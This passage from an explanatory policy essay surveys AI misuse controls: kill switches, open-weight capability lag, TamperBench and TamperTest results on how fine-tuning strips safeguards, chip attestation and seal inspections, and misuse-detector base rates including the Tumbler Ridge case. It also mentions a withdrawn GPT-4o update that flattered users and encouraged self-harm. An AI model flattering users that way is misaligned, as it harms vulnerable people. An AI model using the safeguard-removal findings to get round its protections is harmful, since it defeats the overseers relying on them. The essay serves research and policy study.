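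But updates differ from a kill switch in two ways. They repair faults, so they make the owner's machine safer as well as exposing it to some danger. A kill switch has no such benefit for most owners, though it might deter theft. Owners can also often test an update first or refuse it. In its post, Nvidia defended software that works "with the user's knowledge and consent". It later decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign firms that rent out its chips, which makes that consent less voluntary but doesn't break the promise about kill switches.

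People already accept some of this risk with updates, but it doesn't follow that they should accept more. Whether a shutdown function is worth adding depends on how much misuse it would prevent. As with Clipper, the intended targets may avoid the product or get around the control.

The wiretap analogy would fit much better if an overseer wanted to see what a chip was computing. To look inside a chip's sealed areas, a regulator would need a key or some other way in, which would recreate most of Clipper's problems. The licensing and attestation schemes that CNAS proposed avoid this, but an overseer would learn very little from them about what an operator does.

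With hosted access, the provider usually handles requests in readable form already, so police with a court order for one customer's records don't need special access built into the system. An automated connection that let them search all customers' conversations would add such access. Abelson and colleagues warned about the same arrangement for social networks, where they considered direct police access a weakness even though encryption didn't block access. It is safer for an AI provider's staff to examine each order and send only the records it covers. This is slower, but someone who broke into the police system would get only the records already sent, not access to everyone else's.

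## The case for stopping misuse outside the AI system

Hosted access, chip licences and restrictions in the weights all try to stop misuse in or around the AI system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this is mostly the wrong place to do it. In March 2024 they argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts the model never receives. They see some use for safety training, but want the main defences to be in the places where attackers use a model's output, such as inboxes and social networks.

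### One email, two senders

Suppose a heating company asks a model for a friendly email telling customers that their boiler warranty ends on Friday and that they can renew it at last year's price by following a link to the company's shop. A fraudster could request the same email and send it to the same people, with a link to a copy of the shop that collects card numbers. The model writes the same text in both cases, and it has no access to the page behind the link or to information about who owns it.

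Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff gives a rough idea of how much honest value is lost by refusing such requests. A filter that checks only the text has to block the same share of honest and fraudulent emails, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1. With the Value Ratio of 0.1 from the earlier worked example of their formula, the filter would destroy ten units of honest value for every unit of harm it prevented. An email service can do much better because it can check the sender's address and compare the link with a list of known fraudulent pages. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such scanners and lists the best defence against phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

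They find the same problem in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. Propaganda is harder still to stop, because a model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and the propagandist could add the misleading context himself.

The essay allows a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor first included intimate images made without consent, then withdrew the example because a model can't tell whether the person shown has agreed. But they added that a developer may reasonably refuse to produce any nudity at all. This narrows their argument considerably, because it means a limit in the model can make sense even when the model lacks context, if honest users lose little by it. Limits on the most dangerous weapons questions also seem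 to meet that condition, since Anthropic's newest classifiers rarely refused ordinary traffic.

A provider that reviews an account's whole history has some of the context that a single email lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and call such monitoring a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Their argument is therefore much stronger against restrictions built into the weights than against relying on hosted access. How much monitoring helps depends on how capable the downloadable models are.

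### How far behind the downloadable models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

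The four-month estimate uses a generous standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). By the stricter standard, it was at least five months behind at release.

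The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that companies don't always release their best closed models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that poor service from the firms hosting open models for private testers may exaggerate the difference.

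Tests of cyberattack skills measure dangerous ability more directly. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

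AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't the leader even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on this exercise was longer than the headline range. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The results also can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

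At first it looked as if open-weight models might not catch up soon. A co-founder of the security firm Semgrep told SC Media in *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. In joint British and American government tests, Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, still trailed the best American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

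By October the gap looked smaller. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes another study, in which GLM-5.3 used published Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mythos faced different tests, so this doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 had caught up. But by autumn, people could download a model with some of the ability that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in the spring.

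### Adaptation buffers

Controls on leading AI systems delay access to a dangerous ability but can't deny it permanently. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced systems at any given time and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. The most advanced systems keep getting more expensive to train, so chip controls can reach the few organisations able to build them. But once somebody has achieved a fixed ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster can often be reproduced on a good gaming chip within a couple of years.

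Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few enrichment plants and end up monitoring everyone who owned enough soil. Misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals mostly depends on fixed levels of ability, so she expects any attempt to contain those abilities indefinitely to become more invasive and less effective.

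Toner proposes treating the gap between leading and widely available models as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Earlier warnings or later open-weight releases can lengthen it. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to break into a common type of hospital equipment in March, an open-weight model matches it in September, and hospitals need seven months to replace the equipment. If they start in March, they finish a month too late. If tests had warned them in January, or if the open-weight developer waited until November, they would finish in time. Toner supports modest delays for this reason. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. That is very little time for a hospital, though it may be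 enough to fix a few urgent faults.

The best evidence that defenders can use a delay comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to more capable models and better ways of directing them.

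Mozilla is an unusually well-prepared defender, with specialist engineers and a product that updates itself, while a hospital may run machines that nobody has updated for years. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, one critic of open release points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Toner herself doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. New techniques could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and she doubts society would cope if several such threats arrived within a few years. Still, these are reasons to start preparing sooner, and the same falling costs would be a problem for a permanent ban too.

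### Defences that don't depend on the model

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, where they argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Much of their evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a superhuman scale. These tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because a program's owner can examine it more closely than an outsider can. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the record was less reassuring in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

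The obvious first measure is faster patching, which has to include getting fixes onto users' devices. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it remains exposed. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that these users now face a much larger threat, because working out an attack from a fix used to require scarce expertise. Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests of schools, hospitals and power grids. They would extend bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies' products.

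Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in late 2026 that people called "Black October". Lambert takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. It may be, but a system that depends on exhausted specialists has little capacity left for another such month.

In biology, Toner favours better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. A supplier sees the sequence the customer wants, which is much better evidence of danger than a general question to an AI model about growing cells. Screening works whether the customer used a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. It fails if one capable supplier doesn't screen, so Toner would add disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production.

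The equivalent measures against the boiler fraud are in the email and payment systems. The fraudster needs an account to receive the money, however good his prose is. A bank can delay a large first payment to a new account, or warn the customer that the name on the account doesn't match. These checks annoy some honest customers too, but they apply only to a small number of suspicious transfers.

Prosecution is the last defense against misuse, and it comes when the facts about intent are clearest. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a bill introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Such a law doesn't threaten chemistry teachers, but it deters only people who expect the police to find them, so it is less likely to deter a fraudster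 who runs a downloaded model in another country.

These defences require action by many more organisations than a rule for a few AI companies would. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected them for this reason, because legislators have to find money and agencies have to cooperate, while an order to a developer is quicker. They also admit in an earlier essay that these defences impose large costs on the rest of society while developers keep the profits. That is a serious fairness objection, but it doesn't show that controls on models would work better.

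### DJI gives up its hard limits

The drone maker DJI has tried a version of this approach. For years, its software kept drones out of zones around places such as airports unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025, the company replaced these limits in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. It had made a similar change in parts of Europe a year earlier.

DJI said that American rules make the pilot responsible and had never required the limits. The limits had also delayed pilots with permission to fly, including emergency services. This is another example of missing context, since a drone can detect its location but not whether its pilot has clearance. DJI also pointed to Remote ID, an American rule under which most drones broadcast their identity and position. The authorities therefore kept some ability to monitor flights after DJI gave up its power to block them.

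Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, criticised the change. He thought there was good evidence that the limits had made flying safer, and worried most about pilots who know little about restricted airspace. He has a strong point. A determined attacker could use another drone, so a hard limit mainly protects careless pilots and the people they endanger, whereas a warning protects them only if the pilot heeds it.

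Days before the announcement, a drone hit a firefighting plane over the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service, so the change couldn't have caused the collision. The drone's pilot later pleaded guilty to a federal offence, but his punishment didn't help the firefighters, who had lost a plane when they needed it.

### Threats without a second barrier

How much to rely on outside defences depends on what stands between the model's output and the victim. Email fraud has to get past several barriers, and a bank can sometimes recover the money. Automatic updates are a good defence for well-maintained software, but neglected equipment may have almost none until somebody pays to replace it.

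A biological attack faces more physical obstacles than either. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that obtaining materials, keeping cells alive and spreading a pathogen are all harder than finding information. But if defenses fail, an attack could kill a great many people, and nobody can reverse an epidemic the way a bank can reverse a payment. It therefore makes sense to keep early restrictions here as well, especially those that barely inconvenience honest users. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do, and Toner's buffer cannot exist without some initial restriction.

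Fake intimate images are the clearest case where downstream barriers are weak. Making one requires no chemical order or money transfer that could be blocked, and the image can cause harm within minutes of reaching a school's group chat. A platform can remove it, but only after people have seen it. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report that open models added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws but substantial risk in fake intimate images. Making a sexual image of a child is itself a harm, so defences that act only once the image circulates cannot prevent that harm.

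## Whether protections last once the operator holds the weights or the chip

Defences outside the AI system are weakest against biological attacks and fake intimate images, so for these it matters a lot whether restrictions built into a downloaded model last. Their designers have done most of the testing. By 2026 other researchers had compared many of these restrictions under the same conditions and found that they performed worse than in the designers' own tests.

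Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain what changes when the operator holds the weights. He can switch off any filter that runs beside the model, because the filter is a program on his own computer. He can try to alter the model as often as he likes without having his account closed, and if an attempt ruins his copy, he can start again from the original file. The developer also can't take back a faulty release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

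Someone who removes a model's safeguards can also share the altered model with others. People have already shared thousands of text models altered to disable their safeguards, and altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so they think designers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

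### TamperBench

Teams that propose a defence usually choose their own attacks, scores and stopping points, which makes their claims hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine tests on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other teams had hardened against tampering. Seven of the tests simulate deliberate attacks, and two simulate honest customers who may weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to their own work. Since an attacker with a copy of the model can try many settings and keep whichever works best, the researchers ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and test and kept the worst result.

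The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether a model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. They also gave each altered model 560 questions testing general knowledge and reasoning, and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score. Without this condition, the harmfulness score can be misleading, because a damaged model may agree to anything but be little use to a criminal. When the researchers looked for the most harmful-seeming answers regardless of lost ability, one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on the general test.

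All 21 models failed at least one test badly, with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. For the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Llama 3 8B scored 0.88 in its ordinary form, 0.87 with a defence called CRL, and 0.76 with TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. But TAR cut the model's general score from about 45% to 18% before anyone tampered with it. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR's developers had reported an average loss of 10.6 points, on different questions.

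The researchers then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. One of these four, SDD, uses the same idea as SEAM, the self-degrading model, which the researchers didn't test. Two other defences cut the Llama models' general scores below 10% but still left their average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. In the abstract of their February 2026 version, Hossain and colleagues singled out a defence called Triplet as a leading one. In the abstract of the later conference version, they omit this and conclude that current defences largely fail.

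The defences did better against a weaker attacker, so they might stop someone who gives up quickly. In a test limited to 64 training steps, a defence called Booster, which the researchers had tuned for that test, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. The same approach reduced a Llama model's harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41.

Most of these models were small. In early trials with larger ones, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 on a test where the 8-billion version scored 0.83, so size alone seems unlikely to help. A more important limit is that Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards that work by refusal, not models that had never learned the dangerous facts.

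### How long a safeguard lasts

A model that gives way after 450 training steps has resisted longer than one that gives way after 50, but a test that looks only at the end can't tell them apart. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measured eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of hostile training. Their measure of safety is the share of questions a model gets wrong on the biology test that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. Capability is the model's average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, multiplies the two at each step t and adds up the results over all T steps:

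TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

Two hypothetical models both start with a safety of 0.7 and a capability of 0.6, a product of 0.42. Both finish 500 steps later with a safety of 0.4 and the same capability, a product of 0.24. The first model's product stays at 0.42 until step 400 and then falls steadily, averaging 0.33 over the last 100 steps, so its total is 400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.33 = 201. The second model's product falls steadily over the first 100 steps and then stays at 0.24, so its total is 100 × 0.33 + 400 × 0.24 = 129. Dividing by 500 steps gives averages of 0.40 and 0.26. The published scores are all below 1, so they are evidently averages of this kind.

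Those scores ran from 0.145 to 0.358. A score near 1 is unrealistic, because even a model that guesses gets a quarter of the biology questions right. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model scored highest, though it had no special defence against tampering. The best of three hardened Llama models scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama of the same size and a slightly later version. That 0.005 lead is too small to mean anything, because changing one training setting moved a model's score by 0.022.

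TAR came last, with 0.145 in the table of results and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, because the model got only about 8% of the biology questions right. That is far fewer than it would get by guessing, so it was probably failing to give usable answers at all. Its average capability was only 0.144, and multiplying the two numbers keeps a broken model from being rated as safe. One weakness of the measure is that it combines how little a model knew at the start with how well it resists learning more, so a model that was always poor at biology can outrank one with an effective safeguard.

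### What the field still lacks

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open problems, several of which concern how defences are tested. Developers often report that a defence withstands further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. Nearly all this research covers further training. People can also alter a model in other ways, and no set of tests yet covers all of them.

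Less is known about filtering training data, which has worked in some studies of dangerous biology but failed in one attempt on gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about their filters to explain the difference. It is also unclear whether filtering could remove offensive hacking skills and leave defensive ones. Another open question is how much worse a filtered model with a search engine would do on a complex task than an unfiltered model.

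Researchers can put identifying marks in a model's output or weights to help overseers identify which released model a criminal used, but ordinary modifications can make marks in the output undetectable. Developers could also give users part of a model and keep the rest on their own servers. This would preserve some oversight but add delay, and nobody knows how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing part of a large model.

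Developers' documents contain little on any of this. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Those for six families mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace copies, and only those for gpt-oss reported tests of deliberate tampering. Some developers may have done more than they documented, but customers and regulators can't rely on undocumented work.

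### Restoring an ability or getting it elsewhere

The number of training steps needed to undo a safeguard is a poor measure of whether it is good enough, because attackers care about money, time, skill and the risk of arrest. A fairer measure compares how much of each is involved in restoring a blocked ability with how much is involved in getting it from another source, such as another model, a textbook or a hired expert.

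Let R be the cost of removing a safeguard from a model and A the cost of getting the same capability another way. An attacker will choose whichever is cheaper, so a safeguard on a free model raises the attacker's cost by the smaller of the two. If R is $50 and A is $5,000, the safeguard adds $50. If the developer raises R to $100,000, the attacker will pay $5,000 for the alternative, so raising R above A adds nothing. A safeguard therefore doesn't have to be perfect. But it can lose its value even if no one tampers with it, because A falls to the price of a download as soon as a rival publishes an equally capable model without protection. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so that may happen soon.

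The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole releases. A model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already easy to get elsewhere, though most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. OpenAI made one before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that attackers would succeed and made the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that they could. It did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, it might add slightly to what people could do in biology. These results contributed to the decision to release the model. This was the right comparison to make, although it measured ability and not how hard that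 ability is to get, and the company was judging its own product.

By this measure, refusal training gives a downloaded model very little protection against a determined person. Casper and colleagues think that even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Someone who can't do this can download a model that another person has altered, so R is close to zero for everyone after the first person to alter it.

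Tamper-resistant training makes protections more expensive to remove, but several hundred fine-tuning steps cost little more than several dozen. With TAR, one such training method, an attacker can also avoid the protections at almost no cost by downloading the ordinary Llama model of the same size, which is more capable than the TAR version.

Data filtering seems more likely to last. The longest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran took 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. But the team thinks that collecting good training text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. More precise filters may also help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filters that remove whole documents with filters that remove individual words or parts of words. For the largest models in the study, document filtering made training in the filtered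 subject about 30 times less efficient, and the finer method made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. These figures measure how little a model learns during the original training, not how hard it is to teach the model the subject later.

The high estimate of R is now in dispute. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues' study can lose much of its measured advantage with very little effort. Developers therefore can't infer a high R just because they removed the dangerous text. The comparison used three short runs for each version, so it doesn't show how the filtered model would fare over 10,000 steps.

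Whatever the value of R, A stays low as long as other developers publish unfiltered models of similar ability. Filtering therefore protects the public mainly when the model is much more capable than other downloadable models, or when all the leading developers filter.

### When the operator owns the chip

The same comparison works for chips, where R is the cost of defeating a chip's controls and A is the cost of getting the same computing power without them, perhaps from older chips. The overseer has an advantage over a model's developer because an operator must defeat the controls on each chip separately, whereas one altered model can serve a million people. At $2,000 of skilled labour per chip, defeating the controls would be a modest expense for someone with one chip but would cost a data centre with 10,000 chips $20 million. The advantage disappears if the chips share a secret, or if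 a design fault lets software defeat the controls on all of them at once.

Since the Hopper generation, Nvidia's AI chips have included the sealed areas that CNAS wants to use for proofs about training, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system. These areas protect a customer's data against hostile software, including software run by the cloud company. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that such systems are not designed to be secure against a physical attacker. Designers have increasingly given up physical resistance in return for speed. A customer therefore has to trust the cloud company to guard the machines, because a valid attestation report doesn't show who has physical access to them.

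This suits a bank that rents chips from a large cloud company, because the bank wants protection from other software on the machine and relies on the company to keep intruders out of the building. In chip governance, however, the overseer may distrust the person who controls access to the building. According to the survey, an overseer can't count on today's protected chips to withstand an owner with physical access.

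Stronger hardware exists in other fields. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that manufacturers have for decades put cryptographic processors, which handle secret keys, in enclosures that respond to tampering. FIPS 140, an established certification scheme, rates these enclosures. Adapting them to AI chips is difficult because the chips have different shapes and give off far more heat. An enclosure that must erase its keys when opened may also need a battery to work while unplugged. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests exploring whether tiny physical differences between chips could make the battery unnecessary.

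### Seals and inspections

Tamper-evident enclosures only have to show afterwards that an attack took place. They probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so manufacturers might be able to supply them sooner than enclosures that must withstand an attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as high, within one to five years.

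Inspectors can check a random sample of seals instead of every one. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 sealed chips and its owner has tampered with 500. An inspector who checks 60 at random has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of picking at least one that was tampered with. If the seals reveal only half of all tampering, her chance of detecting any falls to 78%, but checking 120 chips brings it back to 95%. She could work with imperfect seals, provided the owner hasn't learned to replace them without trace. Some seals from the Cold War can apparently be broken, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends combining several kinds of protection. Video cameras, already standard in many data centres, could cover the time between visits.

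If the owner had tampered with only ten chips, the inspector's 60 checks would find one about 6% of the time, even with perfect seals. Inspection, like other chip controls, therefore suits cases in which misuse takes a lot of computing power. Inspectors can't check downloaded weights this way, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

Finding a broken seal doesn't undo the harm, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* stresses that tamper evidence must be backed by enforcement. A monthly inspection leaves time to intervene if an operator needs three months to train a forbidden model, but not if he needs only an afternoon to launch an attack. In that case, the broken seal can only serve as evidence in a trial. Refusing to renew the chips' licences may not stop him, since he may have disabled the licence check on the chips he opened. The penalty has to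 be one that doesn't depend on the chip, such as a fine or a ban on buying more. Inspectors also need access to the building, which a manufacturer or government can demand more easily before it approves a sale than after the chips have arrived.

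## Whether an overseer can recognise misuse

An overseer who can stop a system has to recognise when it is being misused. Machines can recognise some forbidden uses very well. For example, many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, and Adobe Photoshop will not open a good scan of one. Euro notes and many others carry a pattern of small rings that copiers detect. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed the pattern in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation. Photoshop instead uses detection software supplied by a group of central banks, which keep its workings secret.

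Banknote copying is easy to detect because a central bank designs the notes and can print a mark on every one. A forger wants a faithful copy, which has to include the mark. The copying machine needs no information about its user, since hardly anyone has a good reason to make an exact copy of a banknote. If it blocks an honest user by mistake, that user loses a few minutes and nobody calls the police.

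Providers can recognise some misuse of AI by comparing uploaded pictures with digital fingerprints of child abuse images that investigators have already identified. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Detection is less reliable when software has to judge new pictures. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, points out in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that such systems have caught parents who photographed their child in the bath.

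An overseer cannot directly observe what a user intends. Planning a murder and writing a murder mystery are different activities, but O'Reilly asks in *Whistle-Blowing Models* how an AI system, or a human, is supposed to guess which one a user has in mind. The user may not know either, since someone who writes about an attack may be angry, fantasising or still undecided. An overseer looking for planned violence is therefore partly trying to predict what a person will do. Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

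### One flag in a thousand

When a detector looks for something very rare, most of its flags are wrong, even if it is very accurate. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. A detector that catches 99% of them finds about 1,190. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else, it flags about 1.2 million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is right. These numbers are illustrative.

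In general, if p is the share of users who are planning violence, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of other users that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = p·s ÷ (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Raising s from 99% to 100% would barely help. For half the flags to be right, f would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than in the example.

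The provider could ask people to check the flags. At ten minutes each, 1.2 million flags would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers. A second signal can reduce this work, such as whether the user has also uploaded a photograph of a weapon or a map of a school. Suppose that half the real planners have done something like this, but only 1% of the people flagged by mistake, and that reviewers then pass on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the mistaken ones.

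| Stage | Real planners remaining | Other people remaining | Share of cases that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
| Detector and second signal | 594 | 12,000 | 5% |
| Detector, second signal and human review | 535 | 120 | 82% |

The provider now needs about 50 reviewers, and most of the people it reports are real planners. But it misses 665 of the 1,200 planners, most of them because they never gave the second signal. The calculation also assumes that errors in the signals and errors by the reviewers are independent. But work on a single crime story might lead a writer to set off the detector, upload a floor plan and convince a tired reviewer that the plan is real.

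The problem is much smaller for more common behaviour. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to Greenbot's *OpenAI admits 1.2 million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly*. If the hypothetical detector were equally accurate at finding a group of this size, about 60% of its flags would be correct before anyone checked them.

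For mass violence, the example may well be too optimistic, because many people who plan an attack never carry one out. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that the think tank Tech Against Terrorism gave a British public inquiry a list of just over 30 cases in which AI systems helped with mass-casualty attacks. The list includes only known cases. But if 30 users a year went on to attack, and the detector produced 1.2 million flags a week, only about one flag in two million would concern a future attacker.

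### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Reviewers at OpenAI examined the account, and some employees wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it because they didn't see an imminent risk of serious harm, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

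On 10 February 2026 the same person, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) cites police as saying that about 25 others were injured. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

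People now judge OpenAI's June decision with the shooting in mind. At the time, OpenAI had the flagged conversations and knew that its own staff disagreed. Its vice-president of global policy wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February 2026 that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). British Columbia disputes that account and sued OpenAI in September. It alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, which the leadership refused under a "higher threshold" (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*). OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint when the article was published.

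The local police had information that OpenAI probably lacked. They had visited the teenager's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms, but they didn't know about the conversations. A referral would have given them both pieces of information, much like the second signal in the worked example. This is a good argument against OpenAI's decision even without hindsight, because a provider that waits until it can identify a plan by itself will miss cases in which the police already know the rest.

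In September 2026, Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones published the first public report on what was in the two ChatGPT accounts. He described long fantasies about mass killing, discussions of guns and explosives, and a last exchange on the day of the attack about when shootings happen during school hours. That exchange can't have influenced a decision made eight months earlier. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises much of the material without saying which account it came from, so a reader can't tell how much of the worst of it the reviewers had seen. Follman has asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account, and it hasn't answered. Either the detector failed to flag it, or somebody at the company may have had another chance to call the police.

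The province also claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. It might have, but the police had intervened before, and nobody can know what another visit in the summer of 2025 would have led to by the following February.

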